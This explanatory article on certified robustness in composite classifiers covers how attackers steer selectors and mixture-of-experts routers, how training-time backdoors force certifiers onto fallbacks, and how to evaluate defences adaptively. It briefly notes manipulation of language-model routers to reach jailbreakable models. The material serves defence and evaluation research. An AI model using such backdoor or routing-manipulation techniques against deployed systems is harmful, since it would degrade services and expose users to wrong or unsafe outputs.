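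A system that declines few unmodified images can still decline most of them after very small changes. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) examines CCAT, a training method whose networks reject inputs on which they have low confidence. On MNIST with a maximum-change radius of 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of unmodified digits, and its accuracy under attack was 75.50% when rejections of altered digits counted as successes. But for 99.30% of the test digits, a change of at most 0.02, a twentieth of the permitted radius, could make it reject the digit. Each such rejection counts as a success under the correct-or-abstain guarantee.

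## How can the selecting part be attacked?

An attacker can target the selecting part of a system, for example by making CCAT reject a digit that it would otherwise have accepted. The attacker can also push an image from the certified model C to the accurate model K, where one more small change may produce a wrong label, or push images that K would have labelled correctly to C, which makes more mistakes than K. A selector S with certified choices blocks some of these attacks.

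### What a certified selector protects

In the example with 1,000 images, S sends 500 images to C and 500 to K. For 400 of the images sent to C, S provably picks C throughout the perturbation ball.

| Attacker's aim | Protected images | Exposed images |
|---|---|---|
| Move an image from C to K | The 400 on which S provably keeps picking C | The other 100 that S sends to C |
| Move an image from K to C | Those on which S provably keeps picking K | The rest of the 500 that S sends to K |
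| Make a system without K decline an image | The 400 on which S provably keeps picking C | The other 100 that S sends to C |

Moving images from C to K does little extra damage here. C has correct certificates on 60 of the 100 exposed images, and an attacker can spoil those 60 answers only by steering S. But K labels 460 other images correctly, and an attacker can target all of them with an ordinary attack on K. Certifying S doesn't protect those images, because S already sends them to K, which has no guarantee.

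Steering S uses up part of the permitted change, but can still leave a sizeable part of it for fooling K. Suppose the Euclidean limit is 0.5 and S switches to K after a shift of 0.45 in some direction, which is 90% of the limit. If a shift at right angles to that one fools K, the attacker can still add up to √(0.5² − 0.45²) ≈ 0.22 of it, or 44% of the limit.

Moving images from K to C does less harm. C is right on 330 of the 500 images that S sends to K. If an attacker moved all 500 without otherwise confusing C, the composite would label 800 images correctly, the same as C alone, instead of 930. Someone with full access to K would do more harm by attacking K directly, so this attack matters mainly when K is hard to fool or the attacker doesn't know its weights. A defender can rule it out by proving that S keeps picking K, which requires bounds on S but not on K.

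An attacker's ability to force abstention is also provably limited if the system answers only when C's certified radius is at least ε. By the argument for the repaired cascade, changing an image by less than d can't make the system decline it if the radius at the original image is at least ε + d. One of the fixed-noise ImageNet classifiers in the section on smoothed selectors certifies the correct class for 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0. A system that requires a radius of 0.5 would therefore answer 64.4% of unmodified images correctly, and an attacker limited to changes below 0.5 could reduce that by at most 12 percentage points, apart from sampling errors.

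Services that send each question to one of several language models face similar attacks. *RerouteGuard* (2026) lists three goals for someone who manipulates such a router: to raise the operator's computing costs, to lower the quality of the answers, and to enable jailbreaks, in which a model produces output its developer trained it to refuse. The first corresponds to forcing a fallback that needs more computation, and the second to moving inputs onto a weaker model. The third resembles a move from C to K, because the attacker gains by reaching a model that is easier to exploit.

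### Forcing the fallback by tampering with training

The limit on forced abstention assumes that nobody tampered with the model and that the attacker stays inside the ball. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2023) drops both assumptions. The system it attacks certifies each input as it arrives, returns the model's label if the certificate succeeds, and otherwise uses a fallback. During training, the attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. This backdoor makes the certifier fail, whereas most backdoors make a model return a wrong label.

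The backdoor has to stay hidden during testing, so the model must keep its normal accuracy and certification rate on inputs without the trigger. Lorenz and colleagues consider an attacker who trains the model and supplies it to the victim, and a weaker one who can only add some examples to the victim's training data. The trigger in their experiments is a small white square in a corner of the image. On a digit with a black background, this changes 16 pixels by the full range, while the certificates cover changes of at most 5% of the range, so a certificate for the unmarked digit doesn't cover the marked one.

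The earlier version of the paper, *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (2021), gives detailed results for MNIST digits and GTSRB, photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic signs. The table shows the percentage of inputs that go to the fallback, calculated from the share the certifier could certify. The networks were trained using certified training, and the attacker added marked examples equal to 1% of the training data.

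| Dataset | Radius | No attack, ordinary inputs | Backdoor, ordinary inputs | Backdoor, inputs with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 50.8 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 66.2 |
| MNIST | 0.03 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 54.1 |
| MNIST | 0.04 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 15.3 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 59.2 |
| GTSRB | 0.01 | 26.6 | 26.5 | 67.8 |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 98.8% on MNIST and fell only from 90.0% to 89.1% on GTSRB, so a buyer who tested the model on such images would notice nothing. The main certifier was auto_LiRPA, which computes linear bounds on each layer. A second certifier, DeepPoly, certified the same shares of marked and unmarked digits at radius 0.02.

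The backdoor seems to stop working at the largest MNIST radii, but the outcome there is arguably worse, because the user often got a wrong label with a certificate instead of a referral to the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues count a prediction as certified whether or not it is right. The five MNIST networks with certified training averaged only 8.8% accuracy on marked digits, so most of the answers that the system certified at radius 0.05 must have been wrong. The certificates were still sound, since the label was constant around each marked image.

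Lorenz and colleagues' 2021 abstract links a drop of 95 percentage points in certified inputs to adding 1% of poisoned data, but that drop comes from an attacker who controls the whole training process. Against that attacker, the network still labelled 98.6% of marked digits correctly but could certify none of them at radius 0.05, so all of them went to the fallback. Their 2023 abstract reports that 1% of poisoned data can trigger the fallback on up to 100% of marked inputs. In the 2021 results, poisoning reaches 100% only for networks without certified training, which already sent at least 65% of ordinary digits to the fallback at the radii where this happens. For networks with certified training, it reaches at most about two thirds.

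Existing defences did little against the attack. Removing the three quarters of units in the network's second-to-last layer that were least active on ordinary images raised the certified share of marked digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for ordinary digits. Two methods for detecting backdoors missed the backdoor, probably because they are designed to detect ones that push images toward one particular label.

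The damage depends on the fallback. If a is the share of inputs that the certifier declines, the average time per input is the model's time plus a times the fallback's time. Suppose a system reads 10,000 digits a day and a person takes five seconds to check each declined one. At the 2.8% rate in the table, the checks take 23 minutes a day. If every digit carried the trigger, they would take more than nine hours. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. An attacker could overwhelm the reviewers by hiding the trigger in a widely used code library. They conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, even if tests on ordinary inputs suggest it will receive much less.

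In a composite, the fallback is usually K, which can easily handle every input. The attack then harms correctness rather than overloading the fallback, because the trigger sends inputs to the model that has no guarantee. Lorenz and colleagues suggest the opposite arrangement, in which an accurate model answers most inputs and a simpler, more robust one is the fallback. They didn't test composites, and a composite would give an attacker another place to put a backdoor, because S also needs training.

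Lorenz and colleagues want worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can make a system abstain. The ε + d argument gives such a guarantee for small changes to inputs. For triggers, a defender would need guarantees about the training process.

### Router failures and expert failures in vision models

Most measurements of selectors under attack come from the routers in mixture-of-experts models. None of the vision models below has a certificate. A mixture-of-experts model can mislabel an altered image because the router sent it to an unsuitable expert, or because a suitable expert got it wrong.

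Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated the two. They built a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 in which a router in each layer chooses one of two experts, and they trained only the routers against attacks. Accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack rose from 0% to 37.64%. The table groups the attacked test images by whether every router kept its original choice. Chen and colleagues report the 31.74% figure, and the other three are calculated by subtraction from it and their totals.

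| | All routing choices unchanged | Some routing choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| Label still right | 31.74% | 5.90% |
| Label wrong | 44.53% | 17.83% |

Images whose routing hadn't changed accounted for 71% of the wrong labels. The experts themselves failed on these images, which is unsurprising because they had only ordinary training. Images whose routing changed were still more likely to be mislabeled, with three quarters getting the wrong label compared with 58% of the others.

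Training the experts against attacks as well raised overall robustness, but it made the routers easier to manipulate because they had adapted to the old experts. Training routers and experts together reached only 40.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, below the 42.24% of an ordinary network the size of a single path through the model. Chen and colleagues raised this to 45.13% by updating routers and experts in turn, each against fresh attacks. In a composite classifier, a learned selector S could also become easier to manipulate if a designer retrains C but not S.

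Changing the route doesn't always cause an error. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) reports that attacks on an image transformer changed many expert choices in every routed layer, yet the model stayed more accurate under attack than a comparable network without experts. The proposed explanation is that experts on either side of a routing boundary give similar outputs there. Similarly, a switch by S doesn't change a composite's output when both models return the same label. Designers can't count on this agreement, because they choose K and C for their differences.

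A router can also fail to use the most robust experts. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) put mixture-of-experts layers into ResNets for CIFAR-100 and trained them against PGD. They then switched off the router and sent every test image through one fixed expert. On unmodified images, the router was at least about as accurate as any single expert. Under attack, some single experts beat the complete model in three of five models with different numbers of experts. These experts kept about 22% to 25% accuracy, up to 7.5 percentage points more than an ordinary ResNet-18.

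So these routers failed under attack, because the models contained paths that were more robust than the ones the routers chose. This happened with only one of the two training penalties that Pavlitska and colleagues used to spread images across experts. With that penalty, a few experts still received most of the images and therefore most of the adversarial training. With the other penalty, which spread images more evenly, no single expert matched the complete model. The best experts' lead may also be overstated, because Pavlitska and colleagues identified them by their results on the test images.

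*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why routing matters so much. It compares a model that uses only the relevant expert with one that uses all its inputs at once. Under random noise, the model with experts can have lower error as long as the router still chooses correctly. If the noise causes a wrong choice, the advantage may reverse, because a highly specialised expert then handles an input it wasn't trained for.

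In *Robustifying Routers Against Input Perturbations for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Vision Transformers*, Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2025) train the router to choose consistently when the image changes. This raised accuracy on unmodified ImageNet images from 75.23% to 75.92% when one expert handled each part of the image. They also showed how routing changes under random Gaussian noise, but stability under random noise is weak evidence of stability under attack, because an attacker looks for the worst change.

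### Why weak attacks make a selector look strong

Measurements by Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2025) suggested that routers are much harder to attack than experts, which they attributed to the router's simpler design. In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same with standard attacks, but with better attacks they found routers easier to attack than experts. Their adversarially trained model sends each video clip to one of four experts. It correctly labels 49.78% of unmodified clips from UCF-101, a dataset of clips showing 101 kinds of human action. The table shows its accuracy in percent after changes of at most 8/255.

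| Target of the attack | Standard PGD | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Router only | 42.20 | 18.13 |
| Experts only | 31.98 | 28.11 |
| Whole model | 22.09 | 15.05 |
| Router and whole model together | not tested | 4.95 |

The stronger attacks search for the changes that most affect the output for their size, and they adjust the step size for each video frame. The strongest router attack also steers the clip toward the expert that the router had ranked lowest. The combined attack does the same while pushing the whole model toward a wrong label, which reduces accuracy to 4.95%.

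Every row uses the same perturbation ball, so the model is at most 4.95% robust in all of them. The higher figures come from searches that missed some of the altered clips that fool the model. The attack on the whole model could in principle have found these clips, but it missed them because its search gave no particular weight to changing the route.

The combined attack needs the model's weights. When Wang and colleagues tested clips made for one network on a network of a different design, accuracy stayed between about 67% and 82%. This was lower than with the other attacks they tested in the same way, but accuracy did not collapse.

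The gap was largest for a network trained with an earlier defence for video models. It kept 23.08% accuracy under PGD and 22.20% under AutoAttack, but 0.00% under the combined attack. Each round of Wang and colleagues' own defence trains the router, then the weaker experts, then the whole model. This defence kept 36.37%, 34.29% and 33.96% accuracy under the same three attacks. These similar results are a good sign, but the training used attacks from the same family as the test, and a different kind of attack might do more damage.

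### What an adaptive evaluation must include

In an adaptive attack, the tester uses full knowledge of the defence, which for a composite means attacking S and the models together. With hard selection, running PGD on the unmodified composite isn't enough. At an image that S sends to C, K has no influence on the label, so the gradients carry no information about K or how to make S choose it. The attack therefore targets only C and fails if C is robust. In the example with 1,000 images, such a test would leave at least 460 labels intact, although an attacker who can steer S might spoil up to 60 of those.

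A better test attacks each route in turn:

1. For each model that S might pick, search the ball for a single altered image that makes S pick this model and also makes the model return a wrong label. The search can maximise a weighted sum of S's score for the model and the model's error.
2. Repeat the search with different weights, because too much emphasis on S leaves too little of the permitted change for the model, and too little emphasis never switches the route.
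3. Run attacks on S, C and K alone as well, and pass every altered image through the complete composite.
4. Count an image as robust only if the composite labels it correctly after every attack.

Each failure in this test is an actual altered image, so the result is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The reachability estimates for ACE are approximate lower bounds, so reporting both gives a rough range for the true figure. If the composite is smoothed, the search also has to average over many noisy copies of the image, because a change that fools a model on one copy may not affect the vote.

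Three checks can reveal a failed search or another error. First, an attack on the whole composite should do at least as well as an attack on one part. Second, accuracy under attack shouldn't rise with the radius, because a larger radius allows every change that a smaller one does. Wang and colleagues' results fail this check for one defended network, whose accuracy under the router attack rose from 26.37% at 8/255 to 28.13% at 10/255. Third, accuracy under attack should never fall below certified accuracy. If it does, as it did for the published cascades, either the certificates are false or the code has a mistake.

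Accuracy under attack covers only wrong labels, so testers should also report how many images an attack can move from K to C, with the resulting loss of accuracy, and how many it can push to the fallback. If the fallback is a person or a slow verifier, the operator can use the second number to decide how much capacity to provide for altered images. These counts don't cover a trigger that someone planted during training, because the tester doesn't know which mark to try.

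## What does the certificate tell someone who receives the answer?

Researchers compute certified accuracy by certifying unmodified test images whose labels they know. A system in use can only certify the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If so, the certificate describes the ball around the altered image instead of the original, so it supports a different conclusion than a certificate computed in testing.

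### Two altered pictures

Suppose a smoothed composite has σ = 0.5 and an attacker can move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. On an unmodified image of a ship, the selector S picks the certified model C for 99% of noisy copies, and C classifies 90% of them as "ship". These rates give two certified radii, the smaller of which is 0.64, so the composite returns "ship" for every version the attacker can make. But the attacker may lower C's rate of "ship" to 61%, which leaves a certified radius of only 0.14 around the altered image. A user who asks for a certificate at radius 0.5 then gets none, although the label is right.

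On an unmodified picture of a truck, the accurate model K correctly returns "truck", while C returns "ship". S picks C on only 45% of noisy copies, so the composite returns "truck" without a certificate. The attacker moves the picture by 0.5 in a direction that raises S's vote for C to 80% and leaves C's 90% vote for "ship" unchanged. The composite now returns "ship" with a certified radius of 0.42. The certificate is valid because the composite does return "ship" everywhere within 0.42 of the altered picture. The original picture is 0.5 away, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

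| | Ship picture | Truck picture |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | "ship", radius 0.64 | "truck", no certificate |
| Altered by 0.5 | "ship", radius as low as 0.14 | "ship", radius 0.42 |

The wrong answer has the larger certificate, but the size of that certificate is limited. If the composite labels an image correctly and an attacker moves the image a distance d to get a wrong label, the certified radius at the new point is at most d, since a larger ball would contain the original image. So if the radius is larger than any change the attacker could have made, the user knows that the attacker didn't change the label. The label may still be wrong, because the composite may also mislabel the original. In the ImageNet setting of ACES with 80.0% natural accuracy, an attacker limited to changes below 1.0 can get a wrong label certified at 1.0 only on the 20% of images that the system already mislabels.

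### Can a certificate reveal an attack?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure. Their main theorem is that a certificate can accompany a correct or an incorrect label, so its existence doesn't show whether someone has attacked the input. Their example is a classifier that returns the same label for every input with a probability of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, every input would get a certified radius of 0.34, and most of the labels would be wrong. They describe the radius as the distance to the nearest input with a different label, not to the nearest adversarial example as researchers often do, because the starting point may itself be adversarial and the nearest change of label may restore the correct one.

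They add that altered images may tend to have smaller certificates because they lie close to decision boundaries, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. The limit of d gives it some support, provided the user knows how far the attacker could have moved the image. Real attackers need not stay within such a limit, and they may rotate the picture or measure their changes in another norm. An ImageNet picture of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a Euclidean radius of 1.0 guarantees the answer only against changes of up to 0.66/255 in every value. An attacker who shifts every value by a single step (1/255) is outside the certified radius.

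Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable information a user can act on is the absence of a certificate. In a composite, even a missing certificate is a weak signal. At the same ACES setting, at least 68% of unmodified images have no certificate at radius 1.0, so an operator who investigated every missing certificate would investigate most of the traffic. An attacker can also make certificates fail, as the availability attacks in the previous section did.

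Certificates can also help an attacker, who can skip the region within the certified radius when searching for an adversarial example because the label doesn't change there. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This matters more for a composite like ACES, which returns a radius of zero whenever its accurate model K answers, because anyone who sees the radii can pick out the images that have no guarantee.

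### Certified accuracy still holds under attack

These objections concern a single image, whereas certified accuracy is measured over a set of images. *Robust and Accurate* describes it as a sound lower bound on robust accuracy. In the example with 1,000 images, the composite labels 930 correctly and has correct certificates on 400. At least 400 answers stay right no matter how an attacker alters the images within the ball, even if nobody can tell which images the attacker altered.

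An operator can use this to estimate accuracy under attack. If attackers alter a random 10% of the images and succeed wherever no proof rules it out, the expected accuracy is 87.7%. If they can choose which 10% to alter, they pick correctly labelled images that have no certificate, and accuracy falls to 83%.

The bound holds only if the original images resemble the test images, so it doesn't cover an attacker who photographs his own truck fifty times and submits the shot that has no certificate. With a smoothed composite, the system may return no label for an altered image near the edge of the certified ball, because the vote there is almost tied.

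Cullen and colleagues accept a version of this reply, that partial protection is still an improvement, but they expect users who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other security measures. That risk is a good reason to describe certificates more carefully, but it doesn't weaken the lower bound.

### Three kinds of promise

Much of the confusion comes from using "guarantee" for three different promises.

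| Promise | What it covers | Where chance comes in | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Every point in the ball around one input | Nowhere | ACE with interval bounds |
| High probability | Every point in the ball around one input | The noise that the certifier draws | ACES |
| Average | A share of the inputs from some distribution | The inputs themselves | Routing with a calibrated threshold |

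In randomized smoothing, the defender draws the noise, so the certificate covers every change to the input within the radius, including the one an attacker searches for. Some certification research instead treats the change as random. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) separates that research from what it calls the standard case, in which the changes are maliciously designed.

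Certified accuracy combines two of these guarantees. Each certificate holds for every point in one ball, and the reported percentage is an average over test images.

### Routing with an average guarantee

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) gives an example of a guarantee that holds on average. Its system sends each input either to an accurate but opaque random forest of 1,500 trees or to a surrogate, a single decision tree that people can read. Both models predict a number. A small classifier called the gate chooses between them using only the input, before either model runs. An input counts as unsafe if the surrogate's error exceeds the forest's by more than a tolerance.

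The gate gives each input a score, and the system uses the surrogate when the score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, Uddin and colleagues use about 300 calibration inputs kept out of training. For each candidate threshold, they count the unsafe inputs that would go to the surrogate and compute an upper confidence bound on the true unsafe rate. They accept the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. With a target of 20% and a 10% chance of error, a threshold with 14 unsafe inputs out of 100 would pass, and one with 15 would fail.

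The certificate guarantees, with probability at least 90%, that no more than 20% of the inputs sent to the surrogate are unsafe. This holds for any models and any shape of data, as long as calibration inputs and later inputs come from the same source. Across 35 datasets, at the loosest tolerance, the gate sent 66% of inputs to the surrogate, and on average 12% of those were unsafe.

At a stricter target of 10%, the unsafe rate exceeded the target in 7 of the 34 cases where the gate sent any inputs to the surrogate. That is 21%, about twice the permitted 10%. Across all 210 cases (35 datasets at six tolerances), the proportion is about 3%, so the results don't contradict the guarantee. But a user whose gate sends inputs to the surrogate faces the higher rate.

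The proof also seems to have a gap. To justify testing many thresholds, Uddin and colleagues use a principle for tests run in a fixed order, which requires stopping at the first failure. Their procedure starts with the loosest threshold and continues past failures until one passes, so each further threshold is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the gate's scores are random, 21% of inputs are unsafe, and the target is 20%. A threshold passes if the 11 highest-scoring inputs are all safe, or if at most one of the top 18 is unsafe. The chance that at least one of these happens is already about 12%, above the permitted 10%. Starting with the strictest threshold and stopping at the first failure would close the gap.

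Even with a corrected proof, the promise gives no protection against a chosen perturbation, because an altered input doesn't come from the same source as the calibration inputs. The gate is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the input values into a score between 0 and 1. Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.8 requires increasing the sum by 1.39. If the weight vector has length 2, a Euclidean shift of 0.69 in its direction is enough. An attacker could use such shifts to get every unsafe input within that distance routed to the surrogate. An attacker could also submit one unaltered unsafe input repeatedly. Either way, the unsafe rate among the attacker's inputs could be 100% without contradicting the theorem.

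### Which images get the guarantee

ACES gives the guarantee to images on which C's output probabilities are concentrated on few labels. The table shows results for four entropy thresholds θ on 500 CIFAR-10 images, at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, with σ = 0.25 and a certified model trained on noisy images.

| θ | Natural accuracy | S provably picks C | C is also right and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
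| 0.1 | 98.0% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| 0.3 | 94.6% | 30.0% | 29.6% |
| 0.5 | 85.4% | 52.8% | 40.4% |
| 1.0 | 77.8% | 100% | 42.8% |

At θ = 0.1, S provably picks C on 92 images, and C is right and certified on all of them, so on unmodified images like these, a certificate at radius 0.5 is very strong evidence that the label is right. But about four fifths of the images get a correct label without that certificate. *Robust and Accurate* finds the same pattern at a much larger radius of 3.0, where the share of images that C can certify drops quickly as entropy rises.

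The guarantee mostly covers images that C finds easy, which aren't necessarily the ones an attacker cares about. An overall certified accuracy of 40% could mean 80% on five of ten classes and 0% on the other five. Uddin and colleagues similarly warn that their guarantee holds only on average, so the unsafe rate may be much higher within a subgroup. An operator should therefore count certificates separately for each class that matters.

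### Errors over many queries

Each smoothed certificate has its own chance of error, so errors can accumulate with use, which doesn't happen with certificates from interval bounds. ACES limits the chance of error to 0.1% per image, so a service that handles 10,000 images a day could expect up to ten false outputs a day. The actual number is usually lower, because most votes aren't close.

The 0.1% also isn't the chance that a particular certificate is false. Suppose an attacker submits 10,000 images on which S clearly picks C and C's vote is almost tied. ACES allows C's test a 0.05% error rate, so it might decline 9,995 of them and certify five. All five certificates would be false, even though the procedure stayed within its allowed error rate.

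A defender can reduce this risk by accepting a slightly smaller radius. Lowering the permitted error probability to one in ten million per image limits the chance of any error over 10,000 images to 0.1%. With 100,000 noisy copies, this reduces the largest possible radius from 3.79σ to 3.59σ. If C's winning label gets 90% of the copies, the radius shrinks by about 1%.

With the average promise, by contrast, the 10% chance of error applies to the calibration set, which the designer draws once. If that draw was unlucky, the gate sends too many unsafe inputs to the surrogate until someone recalibrates it.

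### What it costs to certify in use

Interval bounds need so little computation that it is practical to certify both S and C on each image as it arrives. Smoothing needs over 100,000 noisy copies of each image, although with the entropy rule both votes can use the same copies.

ACES takes roughly 170 seconds per image on ImageNet, so a service handling 10,000 images a day would need about 20 graphics cards running all the time.

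Many systems don't need to certify inputs in use, because the designer can measure certified accuracy in advance and have the system return only labels. A smoothed composite still has to take both votes, but it can use fewer copies if the designer accepts a smaller radius. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 copies, the system needs a winning share of about 60% to return a label reliably, which reduces the radius by about 0.13. The ship picture with a radius of 0.64 would then reliably get its label only for changes up to about 0.51. With 100,000 copies, the reduction is about 0.01. Systems that refuse uncertified inputs, or whose selector compares C's certified radius with a threshold, have to certify every image that arrives.

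Cullen and colleagues complain that researchers rarely compare these computing requirements across methods. The main competition for neural network verifiers measures success rates and running times under the same conditions, but leaves out randomized smoothing and Lipschitz methods. Comparing computation time alone would be misleading, because smoothing needs only enough memory for one model and can split the noisy copies of an input across any number of GPUs, while bound propagation needs far more memory as networks grow.
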